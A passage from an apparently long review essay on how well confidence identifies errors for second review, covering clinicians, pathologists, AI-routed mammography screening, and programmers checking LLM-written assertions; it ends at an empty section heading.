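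Experience can also make clinicians overconfident. *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure* describes a realistic simulation of critical care in which experienced nurses were generally overconfident about their assessments of patients' risk, while student nurses tended to be underconfident. Aiyer and colleagues think it is too simple to ask only whether calibration improves with experience. In their review, experienced clinicians seemed better at recognising complex cases and adjusting their confidence to them, even though their calibration wasn't always better overall. They suggest that accuracy depends more on medical knowledge and the quality of the information a doctor gathers, while confidence depends more on years of experience and the quantity of information. In one study they reviewed, extra details about a patient made clinicians more confident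 even when the details had no diagnostic value.

### Whether feedback helps

Doctors often don't learn that a diagnosis was wrong, because the patient recovers anyway or goes elsewhere. Giving doctors the correct diagnoses might therefore improve their calibration, and three Dutch experiments have tested this.

Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Performance Standards and Medical Experience on Diagnostic Calibration Accuracy*, asked 42 medical specialists and 43 second-year students to diagnose three cases. Half of the participants saw the correct diagnosis after each case. Everyone then diagnosed three new cases without feedback. The researchers scored each diagnosis as 0, 0.5 or 1, converted the confidence ratings to the same three values, and took the average distance between the two as the calibration error. On the new cases, the error was 0.18 for people who had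 received feedback and 0.26 for those who hadn't, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

The six cases were easy enough that participants could have lowered their calibration error by claiming full confidence every time. The specialists' diagnoses scored 0.91 on average, and full confidence would have reduced their calibration error from 0.19 to 0.09. The students' diagnoses scored 0.66, and full confidence would have reduced their error from 0.39 to 0.34. Unlike the Brier score, this measure rewards extreme confidence ratings. The feedback may therefore have improved people's calibration scores simply by teaching them that they were doing well, without helping them to spot a wrong diagnosis. The specialists' advantage over the students may likewise owe more to diagnostic accuracy than to knowing when they were wrong.

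Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, tried the same kind of feedback on harder cases. Sixty-nine residents in general practice diagnosed 12 written cases, and about half of them saw the right answer after each one. They got roughly 42% right with or without feedback. Feedback made no significant difference to their calibration, but it did lower their confidence in the diagnoses they got right:

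| Average confidence (1 to 9) | Right diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 6.49 | 5.30 | 1.19 |
| Feedback | 5.90 | 5.11 | 0.79 |

If anything, feedback made the residents' confidence less useful for telling correct diagnoses from incorrect ones, although the researchers ran this comparison only after seeing the main result. They suggest that residents who kept learning of their mistakes became more cautious about all their diagnoses, and that participants in Nederhand's experiment may have settled on a high rating and kept giving it. Both results would follow if people learn from feedback how often they are right overall, but not which cases they are likely to get wrong.

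*Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explaining the correct diagnosis improves calibration more than only telling interns whether they were right. Interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing from five options for each. Some got no feedback, some learned whether they were right, and some also saw how to recognise the correct diagnosis. The 116 interns who completed the study then diagnosed 10 new X-rays without feedback.

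Interns without feedback got 49% of the new X-rays right. Those who had only been told whether they were right got 65%, and those given explanations got 68%. Average confidence was 5.7 out of 10 without feedback and 6.4 in both feedback groups. If those ratings are read as percentages, the interns without feedback were overconfident by 8 points. Feedback removed that overconfidence because it made the interns better at reading X-rays. Staal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the interns also became better at judging their own accuracy.

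The study's own measure of calibration was R², the share of the variation in interns' accuracy that their confidence accounts for. It rose from 0.05 without feedback to 0.12 with simple feedback and 0.19 with explanations, but on the difficult X-rays it stayed at 0.01 or 0.02 regardless of feedback. Because this R² compares interns with one another, it shows whether the more confident interns were more accurate, but not whether an intern felt less sure about the particular X-rays he or she got wrong.

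In the research that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed, asking clinicians to consider alternative diagnoses improved both accuracy and calibration. Telling them to reflect without further guidance did not, and neither did training courses.

### Who asks for help

Even a doctor who is less confident in wrong diagnoses than in right ones has to act on that doubt. Friedman became interested in the subject through designing software that advises doctors. If doctors know when they need help, the software can give advice only when asked. Otherwise, it has to interrupt them, and they will get a lot of advice they don't need.

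The figures for his residents and faculty indicate roughly how well waiting would work. If residents got help whenever they wanted it, they would get it on 63% of cases, including 73% of those they misdiagnosed. Faculty would get help on 60% of cases, including 75% of those they misdiagnosed. Offering help on cases picked at random would do only a little worse. Friedman points out in Today's Hospitalist that help can also do damage, because a doubtful doctor may abandon a correct diagnosis after getting outside advice. Faculty wanted help on nearly half of the cases they had diagnosed correctly.

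Outside the laboratory, the link between confidence and help-seeking is less consistent. Aiyer and colleagues cite research in which less confident hospital doctors ordered more tests, as Meyer's results would suggest, but also research linking higher confidence to more specialist referrals. Doctors may refer a patient because they doubt their diagnosis, or because they are sure the patient has a condition only a specialist can treat.

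After each diagnosis in Helm and colleagues' study, participants chose between doing nothing, ordering tests, consulting somebody and starting treatment. For each participant, the researchers again calculated gamma, this time between confidence and whether the participant chose to act at all. It was 0.53 for dermatologists, 0.24 for residents and 0.09 for students. This was the only measure on which dermatologists differed significantly from residents. Long practice may therefore improve how doctors use their confidence more than it improves the accuracy of that confidence. However, the measure captures more than help-seeking, since starting treatment counts as acting and doing nothing is the right choice for a harmless mole.

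Ten of the photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Participants misdiagnosed it 37% of the time, but in about two-thirds of those cases they still chose tests, a consultation or treatment, so the error could still have been corrected. In the remaining third (12% of all melanoma judgements), they recommended doing nothing.

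## Pathology and mammography: choosing which cases get a second reading

Few hospitals can afford to have two specialists read every case, so they need a rule for choosing which cases get a second reading. One rule is to recheck the cases that the first reader felt unsure about, and another is to recheck those that a machine scores as most suspicious.

### The arithmetic of routing

The hypothetical grader passed 895 items, 40 of which contained a missed error. Suppose there is time to recheck the 179 items, or one in five, that the grader was least confident about. If the grader's confidence is unrelated to which items contain missed errors, those 179 will contain about 8 of the errors. If half of the missed errors are among the least confident fifth, they will contain 20. The table shows how many of these errors a second grader with a detection rate of 60% would catch.

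| Items rechecked | Missed errors among them | Errors caught | Rechecks per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 179 chosen at random | 8 | 5 | 37 |
| The 179 least confident | 20 | 12 | 15 |
| All 895 | 40 | 24 | 37 |

Routing also limits false alarms. If the second grader wrongly rejects 5% of good items, rechecking everything would produce about 43 false alarms, and rechecking the least confident fifth would produce about 8.

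When a fixed number of one grader's least confident cases get a second reading, only the order of the confidence reports matters, so the choice depends on resolution (how well confidence separates right judgements from wrong ones) and not on calibration. Calibration matters if the rule is a fixed cut-off, such as "recheck anything below 90%", because an overconfident grader will send too few cases for review. It also matters when several graders share a fixed number of second readings, because cases passed by the most confident grader may never rank among the least confident.

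Finding half of the missed errors in the least confident fifth is fairly ambitious. If confidence in right and wrong passes follows two bell curves of equal width, reaching half requires an area under the ROC curve of about 0.74. With an area of 0.65, the least confident fifth would contain about 15 of the 40 missed errors, and the second grader would catch 9 of those 15.

Even a perfect second grader can't catch the missed errors that the first grader was confident about, because nobody sends those items for review.

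The 60% detection rate is also optimistic, because errors that one grader missed tend to be harder to catch than average. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, which used about 258,000 Danish mammograms, the first reader found 63.7% of the cancers, and two readers with a third person settling disagreements found 73.9%. On balance, the extra reading recovered only about 28% of the cancers the first reader had missed. Some of those may not have been visible on the scan, since the count includes any cancer diagnosed in the next two years. At a 28% detection rate, rechecking all 895 items would catch 11 errors instead of 24, and rechecking the least confident fifth would catch between 5 and 6 instead of 12.

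### Twelve rules for breast biopsies

A pathologist examines a tissue sample under a microscope and makes a diagnosis. In this research, pathologists report how confident they are in their own diagnoses, but it is the second pathologist who checks someone else's work.

*Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation of breast histopathology* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) used real readings to simulate different rules for choosing which cases get a second reading. Each of 115 American pathologists read one of four sets of 60 breast biopsies (240 in total). They classified each biopsy as benign, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) or invasive cancer. They also said whether the case was difficult or borderline, and whether they would want a second opinion or their laboratory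 would require one. Three experienced breast pathologists had agreed on the reference diagnoses.

The researchers simulated second opinions by taking every possible trio of pathologists who had read the same biopsy and treating them as the first, second and third reader. When a rule called for a second opinion and the first two readers agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed, the third reader's diagnosis settled it, and if all three differed, the researchers used the middle one. This produced about 5.1 million simulated cases.

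A single pathologist got 24.7% of the biopsies wrong. Getting a second opinion on every case lowered this to 18.1%. That took more than two readings per biopsy, because the first two pathologists disagreed on about 30% of cases and a third had to read those.

The error rate was 19.2% when cases got a second opinion only if the pathologist wanted one or the laboratory required one. That achieved five-sixths of the improvement from getting second opinions on every case. Pathologists wanted second opinions on 35% of cases, and laboratory policies would have added more. The other triggers based on the first reading, such as a case being difficult or borderline, gave error rates between 19.2% and 23.9%.

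The least effective of these rules was to seek a second opinion only after a diagnosis of invasive cancer, which left the error rate at 23.9%, not significantly better than a single reading. Yet about two-thirds of American laboratories have second-opinion policies, and most of those require a second look at new diagnoses of invasive cancer. These checks find few errors because pathologists misclassified only 3.9% of the invasive cancers, compared with 52.2% of the cases of atypia. A laboratory may still have good reason to double-check a diagnosis that leads to major surgery.

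The pathologists seem to have known that atypia was the risky category, since they wanted a second opinion on 66% of the cases they diagnosed as atypia. Readers of Glenberg's contradictory texts failed to use this kind of general knowledge about difficulty. Its usefulness is limited, though, because a pathologist who mistakes atypia for harmless tissue may see no reason to want a second opinion. Under every rule, more than a third of the atypia cases were still misdiagnosed.

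Elmore and colleagues also found that second opinions reduced errors in cases the first pathologist had not marked as difficult, borderline or needing a second opinion, though by less than in marked cases. Some errors were therefore in cases where the first pathologist was confident, and these would remain if only doubtful cases got a second reading.

These error rates are much higher than those in a working laboratory because the researchers deliberately included many difficult cases. Each pathologist also saw only one slide per case, and the second reader did not know the first reader's diagnosis. In practice, a second reader who knows the first diagnosis may be inclined to agree with it.

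### When second opinions don't find the misses

The same approach gave less encouraging results for skin lesions. In *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019) had 187 pathologists each read 48 biopsies of moles and melanomas, and sorted the diagnoses into five classes of increasing severity. The last column matters most for finding missed errors, because a diagnosis that is too mild can leave a dangerous lesion in place.

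| When there was a second opinion | Wrong overall | Too severe | Too mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 47.9% | 6.3% | 41.6% |
| After a first diagnosis of invasive melanoma | 48.5% | 3.8% | 44.7% |
| When the first pathologist wanted one | 45.5% | 4.3% | 41.2% |
| Always | 44.8% | 3.1% | 41.7% |

The pathologists' doubts helped identify which cases needed a second opinion, at least as measured by the overall error rate. They wanted second opinions on 43% of cases, and getting those achieved 77% of the improvement that second opinions on every case would bring. Choosing 43% of cases at random would have achieved about 43% of it. But nearly all of the improvement came from correcting diagnoses that were too severe. Even second opinions on every case did not reduce the number of diagnoses that were too mild.

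Letting the majority decide helps only if most readers would get a case right. If each reader has a probability *p* of calling a lesion too mild, independently of the others, the final diagnosis is too mild with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

The formula gives a rate lower than *p* when *p* is below one half and higher when *p* is above it. For moderately abnormal moles, 63% of single readings were too mild, and second opinions raised that to 66%. For thicker melanomas, 28% of single readings were too mild. If these melanomas had all been equally hard to read, the formula gives a rate of 19% with second opinions. The rate fell only to 26%, which means that most pathologists rated some of these melanomas too mildly, while hardly any made that mistake on others.

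Rechecking only the diagnoses of invasive melanoma led to more diagnoses that were too mild, because second readers could outvote a severe diagnosis but never reviewed a mild one. A policy that rechecks only a grader's rejections can likewise remove false alarms but cannot find errors the grader missed.

Who gave the second opinion made more difference. General pathologists reading alone got 52.8% of the skin cases wrong. The error rate was 50.1% when other general pathologists served as second and third readers for every case, and 40.7% when specialists in skin pathology did. A single specialist reading alone got 40.5% wrong, so a laboratory would have done about as well by sending every case straight to one specialist.

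These results call for caution because three experts decided what counted as correct. There is no sharp boundary between an abnormal mole and an early melanoma, as Piepkorn and colleagues acknowledge, so each pathologist has to decide where to draw the line. Errors toward a milder diagnosis were almost seven times as common as errors toward a more severe one, so the experts may have drawn the line lower than most working pathologists do. The specialists may also have done better partly because they share the experts' conventions.

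### How well pathologists' confidence separates right from wrong

In *Are Pathologists Self-Aware of Their Diagnostic Accuracy?*, Clayton, Eguchi and colleagues (2023) examined how confident the same two groups of pathologists had been in each diagnosis, on a scale from 1 to 6. The area under the curve averaged 0.66 for the breast pathologists and 0.64 for the skin pathologists. Both figures are better than chance but well short of the 0.74 needed to put half of the missed errors in the least confident fifth.

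These averages cover all diagnoses, including severe ones, and confidence may separate right from wrong less well for passes alone. But the pathologists rated their confidence in a specific diagnosis, such as a particular type of melanoma, while the researchers scored only the broader class. If a pathologist was sure of the class but not the type, their rating would have understated their confidence in the class, which may have lowered the figures.

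Expertise made no detectable difference to how well pathologists could tell which of their diagnoses were mistaken. The average area was 0.65 for specialists in skin pathology and 0.63 for the others, and 0.66 for both experts and non-experts in breast pathology. Years of practice, number of cases and self-reported general confidence didn't predict this ability either. The specialists in skin pathology made far fewer mistakes, but were about as poor as everyone else at identifying them. Clayton and colleagues suggest that pathologists rarely improve at this because they often get no feedback on whether a diagnosis was right, or get it months or years late.

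Individual scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.87 in the skin study and from 0.47 to 0.85 in the breast study, but the real differences between pathologists are probably much smaller. Each score is based on only 48 or 60 cases, so chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.08, and the observed standard deviations were 0.10 and 0.09. The ranges are therefore weak evidence that a laboratory should trust some pathologists' doubts and ignore others'.

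The researchers also found that pathologists with higher scores made better use of second opinions. In the breast study, the odds that a pathologist with an area of 0.8 would ask for one were four times as high for wrong diagnoses as for right ones, compared with 1.6 times as high for a pathologist with an area of 0.5. This is partly circular, because pathologists rated their confidence in a case and answered the question about a second opinion at the same time. Anyone who happened to feel doubtful about the cases they had misdiagnosed would do well on both measures.

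A smaller study of 16 British pathologists, *What factors influence cellular pathologists' confidence in case reporting?*, similarly found that they were highly confident overall, but generally less so when their diagnosis was wrong.

### Routing mammograms by an AI's score

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women tested whether an AI system could choose which scans needed the second radiologist. The system's score measures how suspicious a scan looks, so choosing scans this way doesn't depend on whether a radiologist notices their own doubt.

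In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure and results for the first 80,000 women. The software gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In both groups, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment.

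*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which come closest to a count of missed errors. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

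| | With AI | Standard double reading | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |

The group screened with AI support had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the true effect could be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

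Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group (95% confidence interval 76.4% to 84.2%) and 73.8% in the control group (68.9% to 78.3%), a statistically significant difference. This percentage can rise even if screening misses just as many cancers, because finding more cancers also raises it. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but the percentages imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, those that turn up after screening (about 82 with AI and 93 without). If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, screening would still have found 78.4% of its cancers.

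Perhaps the next screening round would have found some of the additional cancers, in which case women benefited from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm. Most were small invasive cancers, and the lowest-grade cancers in situ did not increase, which Hernström and colleagues take as a sign that the extra detection was useful. Part of the difference could also be due to chance, if more women in the AI group happened to have cancer.

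### What the routing itself achieved

The cancers were concentrated in the high-scoring scans. Among the first 40,000 women screened with AI, the 7% of scans that scored 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers that radiologists found. The 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7 contained six of them. But these figures overstate how well the score separates scans with cancer from those without, because the radiologists looked harder at high-scoring scans and could more easily have missed a cancer in a low-scoring one.

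A better test is how the software scores cancers that radiologists missed without its help. According to Lång and colleagues, retrospective studies of the same version of the software found that 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers scored 10, but only 45% of interval cancers did. The figures in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* were 93% and 40%. So more than half of the missed cancers scored below 10 and would have gone to a single reader.

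Still, putting 40% to 45% of the missed cancers in roughly the top tenth of scans is impressive, especially since many interval cancers show no clear signs on the earlier scan. If a pathologist's confidence had an area of 0.65, about 22% of missed errors would fall in the least confident tenth of cases under the bell-curve model. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but a separate examination of the image seems to provide information that the first reader's doubt does not.

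The workload saving clearly came from the routing. Every woman in the AI group needed one reading, and 3,800 high-scoring scans needed a second. Adding two readings for each of the 2,023 meetings about doubtful cases, and a second reading for each of the 368 scans the software failed to score, brings the total to 61,257 readings, almost exactly the number reported.

Having only one radiologist read most scans gives people fewer chances to notice a cancer, so it shouldn't by itself explain the extra cancers found, unless radiologists read more carefully when they know nobody will check after them. In the Norwegian data, 21 of the 949 cancers found at screening scored below 10 and had been picked out by only one of the two radiologists. Using only one of the two, chosen at random, would have missed about half of these 21 cancers, or roughly 1% of all the cancers found.

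But the radiologists in the Swedish trial also knew each scan's score when they read it, which the control group's radiologists did not. For scans that scored 8 to 10, they could turn on marks showing where the software had found something suspicious. For the top 1% of scores, they had instructions to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Lång and colleagues intended the scores to make readers more cautious about raising an alarm on low-risk scans and less likely to overlook something on high-risk ones.

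The trial tested the AI's scores, marks and routing together against ordinary double reading, so it can't separate the effect of the routing from the effect of showing radiologists the scores and marks. Researchers could separate them by using the score to assign readers but hiding it from them, or by showing radiologists the AI's output while still having two people read every scan.

Hernström and colleagues cite two other studies in which a single reader plus AI found only 4% to 5% more cancers than double reading without AI. In one of them, radiologists saw the AI's output only when they met to discuss scans it had flagged. Showing the output during the first reading may explain much of the larger gain in MASAI, but the studies also used different software.

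Despite the instruction, the radiologists recalled only 39% of the women whose scans the AI ranked in the top 1%, and false alarms did not increase. Trusting a low score too much would be harder to notice than trusting a high one too much. In the group that scored 1 to 7, radiologists found about one cancer per 5,000 scans, so someone who passed every scan after a glance would almost always be right. Lång and colleagues warn that readers could come to rely too heavily on the AI over time. The trial's outcome measures did not include the radiologists' confidence, so it is unclear whether a low score made them surer of a pass than the image alone would have.

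A fixed cut-off may also not work as planned on new scans. The makers had set the scale so that about 10% of scans would score 10, but in the trial only 7.2% did, so fewer women than planned got a second reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when British clinics tried Google's mammography AI on live cases, the scans differed enough from the earlier test data that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold.

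## Programmers judging specifications written by AI

AI helped people check scans in the Swedish mammography trial, but in software it now often produces the work itself, and programmers have to decide whether to trust it. Reading the code takes a long time, so some researchers want programmers to check something shorter. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that AI should also help write precise statements of what the code should do. A programmer would review the statements, and a computer could check the code against them.

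Having programmers check AI-written specifications only works if they notice when a statement is wrong. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found that programmers often don't, and that they are about as confident when mistaken as when right.

### A wrong assertion that looks right

An assertion is a line in a program that states a condition that should be true at that point. If the condition is false when that line runs, the program stops with an error. A postcondition is an assertion about the output of a function, a piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result.

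One function in the experiment takes two lists and returns the values they share, sorted and without repeats. Given [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], it returns [2, 3]. The correct postcondition requires every returned value to be in both lists, and the returned list to be sorted and free of repeats. The incorrect postcondition requires the returned list to equal a sorted copy of the first list that keeps only the values that are also in the second list and occur exactly once in the returned list.

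The incorrect assertion can reject a correct answer when the first list contains repeats. Suppose the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4. The function correctly returns a single 1. The assertion keeps both 1s from the first list, because 1 occurs only once in the returned list, and then compares 1, 1 with 1. The two don't match, so the program stops. The "exactly once" condition counts occurrences in the returned list, so it doesn't guard against repeats in the first list, although it appears to.

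Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognised it as incorrect, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it. The experiment collected about 14 judgements per assertion on average, so the 10% may be one or two people. The function's description gives two examples of inputs and outputs, and the incorrect assertion passes both.

An assertion counts as "correct" here if it never rejects a right answer, even if it accepts some wrong ones. The correct postcondition above, for instance, would accept an empty list as the answer even if the two lists shared values.

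### How well 86 programmers did

Kaufman and colleagues recruited 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. The programmers judged one assertion at a time and rated their confidence in each verdict from 0 to 5, whereas the inspectors at Bosch had estimated what share of the defects they had found.

The study used 26 small functions, each with one correct and one incorrect postcondition. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the postconditions for an earlier study, *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023). Each participant's survey had ten items, each showing a function's description, its code and one assertion. Participants were to assume that the code was correct. Each item had five versions, one without a comment and four with different kinds of comment explaining the assertion in plain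 English.

| | Correct assertion | Incorrect assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Share judged rightly | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| Average time when judged rightly | 103 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Average time when judged wrongly | 108 seconds | 97 seconds |

Average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 in all four cases. The paper's title calls the programmers overconfident, but ratings like these can't establish that. They do show that programmers who wrongly accepted an assertion were practically as sure as those who rightly accepted one, so their confidence would be almost useless for choosing which acceptances to recheck.

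Response time wouldn't help much either in identifying the errors programmers miss. Programmers who accepted an incorrect assertion took 97 seconds, about 26 seconds less than those who caught it. But those who accepted a correct assertion took only 103 seconds, so time would do little to distinguish wrong acceptances from right ones.

Accuracy did not vary detectably with programming experience, skill in Python, practice in writing assertions or experience using AI models.

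Kaufman and colleagues designed the experiment to test the comments, and noticed the gap between correct and incorrect assertions only when they began analysing the data. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but its size depends on which incorrect assertions they used. They left out assertions that had syntax errors or were logically trivial, which probably removed some of the easiest errors to catch.

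### What programmers would let through

Suppose an AI model writes 1,000 assertions and 100 of them are incorrect. At the rates in the experiment, programmers would accept 51 of the incorrect assertions and 665 of the correct ones. Checking would reduce the share of incorrect assertions only from 10% to 7.1% (51 of 716), and programmers would reject 235 correct assertions while catching 49 incorrect ones.

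In the experiment, half of the assertions were incorrect, and about 41% of those that participants accepted were wrong. Real models write a smaller share of incorrect assertions. Endres and colleagues found that GPT-4 could write a correct postcondition for up to 96% of their programming problems, and Lahiri notes that its postconditions were substantially better than GPT-3.5's, which suggests that quality rises with a model's ability. If only 2% of assertions were incorrect, 1.4% of the accepted ones would be wrong. But programmers would then reject 26 good assertions for every bad one they caught, and many would probably stop checking.

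These figures hold only if programmers would catch the same share of a newer model's errors. They might catch a smaller share if better models make subtler mistakes. Kaufman and colleagues also expect the problem to be worse in larger programs, since each function in their study was short enough to understand on its own. But a programmer at work knows what the code is for and can run it on a few awkward inputs. Running the list function on 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4 would have exposed the incorrect assertion.

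### How programmers missed the errors

To find out how people reached their verdicts, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more developers to think aloud while judging assertions for five of the functions. Each developer saw three incorrect assertions and two correct ones, all with accurate comments.

The programmers usually read the description first and then looked for its requirements in the code. They commonly compared the assertion with the function clause by clause. This works well when the assertion leaves something out. For example, one function checks whether three numbers are all integers and whether one is the sum of the other two. The incorrect assertion left out the integer check, and that omission is easy to spot. Comparing clauses works badly on the list example because every requirement seems to match some part of the assertion.

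Developers also traced the logic step by step or tried out examples. The most useful example is an input on which the assertion fails, because one is enough to prove the assertion wrong. Developers used such counterexamples in 18 of the 29 cases where they rejected an assertion, but in 14 of those 18 they were confirming an existing suspicion. Someone who suspects nothing has less reason to look for a counterexample, so the error can go unnoticed.

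In 12 of the 50 judgements, developers relied at least partly on intuition, saying for example that an assertion sounded right. Seven of those 12 were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. Rechecking the intuitive judgements (24% of the total) would therefore have found 64% of the mistakes. The numbers are tiny, and the researchers identified the use of intuition from transcripts, but asking "how did you check this?" may be a better way to find missed errors than asking "how sure are you?"

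The published counts also imply that these ten developers caught 24 of the 30 incorrect assertions, or 80%. In the main experiment, participants caught an average of 49% of the incorrect assertions for the same five functions. The ten developers may have been better programmers, but having to explain their reasoning to a researcher may also have made them check more carefully. If so, participants in the main experiment were able to catch many of the errors they missed, but didn't put in enough effort.

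### Do programmers trust AI too much?

Kaufman and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between correct and incorrect assertions. Programmers may be biased towards accepting what an AI has written, or it may be harder to show that a logical statement is wrong than to confirm that it is right.

The main experiment had no human-written assertions for comparison, so it can't show that people were trusting AI in particular. Its results for the five functions in the think-aloud study also don't look like a uniform bias towards acceptance:

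| What the function does | Accepted the correct assertion | Accepted the incorrect assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the values that two lists share | 92% | 90% |
| Checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given threshold | 77% | 82% |
| Checks whether two strings of brackets can form a balanced string | 18% | 18% |
| Checks whether three numbers are integers and one is the sum of the others | 82% | 25% |
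| Finds the largest even number in a range | 61% | 40% |

For the first three functions, participants accepted both versions about equally often. They approved nearly everything for the shared lists and rejected nearly everything for the brackets, as if they were judging how plausible each assertion looked. Kaufman and colleagues chose these functions for their large gaps in accuracy, so they are extreme cases. Still, simple trust in AI would not explain why participants rejected 82% of the correct assertions about brackets.

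People also too readily approve specifications that aren't presented as an AI's work. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether a set of formal rules would guarantee that a team won a game of capture the flag. Participants were usually right about valid rules but usually wrong about rules that left the team a way to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan instead of considering every plan the rules allowed.

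Participants familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, tended to score somewhat better. But the 13 who knew these methods well were very confident, and they were no less confident when they were wrong.

Other experiments have tested directly whether an AI label makes programmers more lenient:

- Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers rate the same four pieces of code. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference, although some engineers may not have noticed it. A junior job title did lower the ratings.
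- Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners reviewing code that humans had written. When a label attributed a passage to an AI model, reviewers looked at it for longer, though their eye movements did not suggest a more thorough reading.
- In the survey *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers said they would be less willing to accept AI-generated changes without further explanation than human ones, even when the code had passed its automated tests.

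None of these results measures how many errors reviewers missed, but they give little sign that programmers judge AI-written specifications more leniently. The gap more likely exists because people accept an assertion when they can't find anything wrong with it. If so, the accuracy of their acceptances depends on how hard they looked for errors.

The programmers' tendency to accept assertions also isn't the main reason they missed so many errors. Under the bell-curve model from signal detection theory, programmers with the same ability but no bias either way would have judged about 62% of correct assertions and 62% of incorrect ones accurately. If 10% of assertions were incorrect, their residual error rate would be 6.4% instead of 7.1%. Making programmers more suspicious would mostly replace missed errors with false alarms, unless it also made them check better.

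### Explanations that raise confidence

AI models usually explain the code they write. Kaufman and colleagues found that comments, even exact ones, did not significantly improve people's accuracy in judging assertions, although they had predicted before collecting data that comments would help. People also spent about 20 seconds longer on an assertion when it had an exact comment.

The most troublesome comments were "under-specified", which means they left out one of the assertion's requirements. For the list function, such a comment might say that the values must be shared and sorted but omit that they must not repeat. Participants judged 54% of assertions correctly with these comments, compared with 63% with no comment. That difference was not a formal finding, but accuracy was significantly lower than with exact comments (p = 0.037). Participants were also more confident with under-specified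 comments than with no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99, p = 0.005).

It is fairly likely that these explanations made people more confident, but less certain that they made people worse at the task. The researchers could compare three kinds of flawed comment with exact ones. Correcting for these three comparisons would make the accuracy result non-significant, while the confidence result would remain significant after a similar correction. A short, simple comment may make readers feel they have understood an assertion, much as the students in Glenberg's experiments felt they had understood texts that contradicted themselves.

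*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that explanations increase trust. In the study, 34 people saw an AI's recommendations to accept or reject code changes. They gave the highest trust ratings when the AI explained itself fully, but agreed with it most often, 89% of the time, when it listed comments without detailed explanations. We can't tell from agreement alone whether the people who disagreed more were judging better or worse.

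Confidence may also have little to do with how much checking a person does. In a survey of scientists who program with AI, *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), people who used more ways of checking AI-written code were no more confident in their ability to evaluate it (correlation 0.05). Respondents' confidence in evaluating code was more closely related to how much confidence they had in the AI tool (0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30).

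### Writing the specification first

Programmers might become more cautious if they had to spell out the requirements themselves. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, asked 72 people to write a small program with ChatGPT and predict how well the program would do on 33 hidden tests. They were judging code they had produced with an AI's help rather than reviewing someone else's assertion.

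One group could start prompting straight away. A second group first filled in a basic template for the requirements, and a third had to work through a detailed one, including edge cases and things the program must never do. The figures below follow from the published failure counts and gaps:

| | Expected to pass | Passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No specification | about 58% | 35% | +23 points |
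| Basic specification | about 46% | 40% | +6 points |
| Detailed specification | about 43% | 66% | −22 points |

The detailed template nearly halved the number of failures and made people less confident. Onagh and Nayebi describe this as better calibration, but people went from overconfident to equally underconfident. Underconfidence is usually safer, since it leads people to check too much. The figures are group averages, so they don't show whether people could tell which programs were faulty. The hidden tests also included rules that the task description didn't state, so some people may have been predicting their program's results against a different standard. Neither skill in Python nor familiarity with AI models was significantly related to the gap between confidence and results.

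### When AI reviews the code

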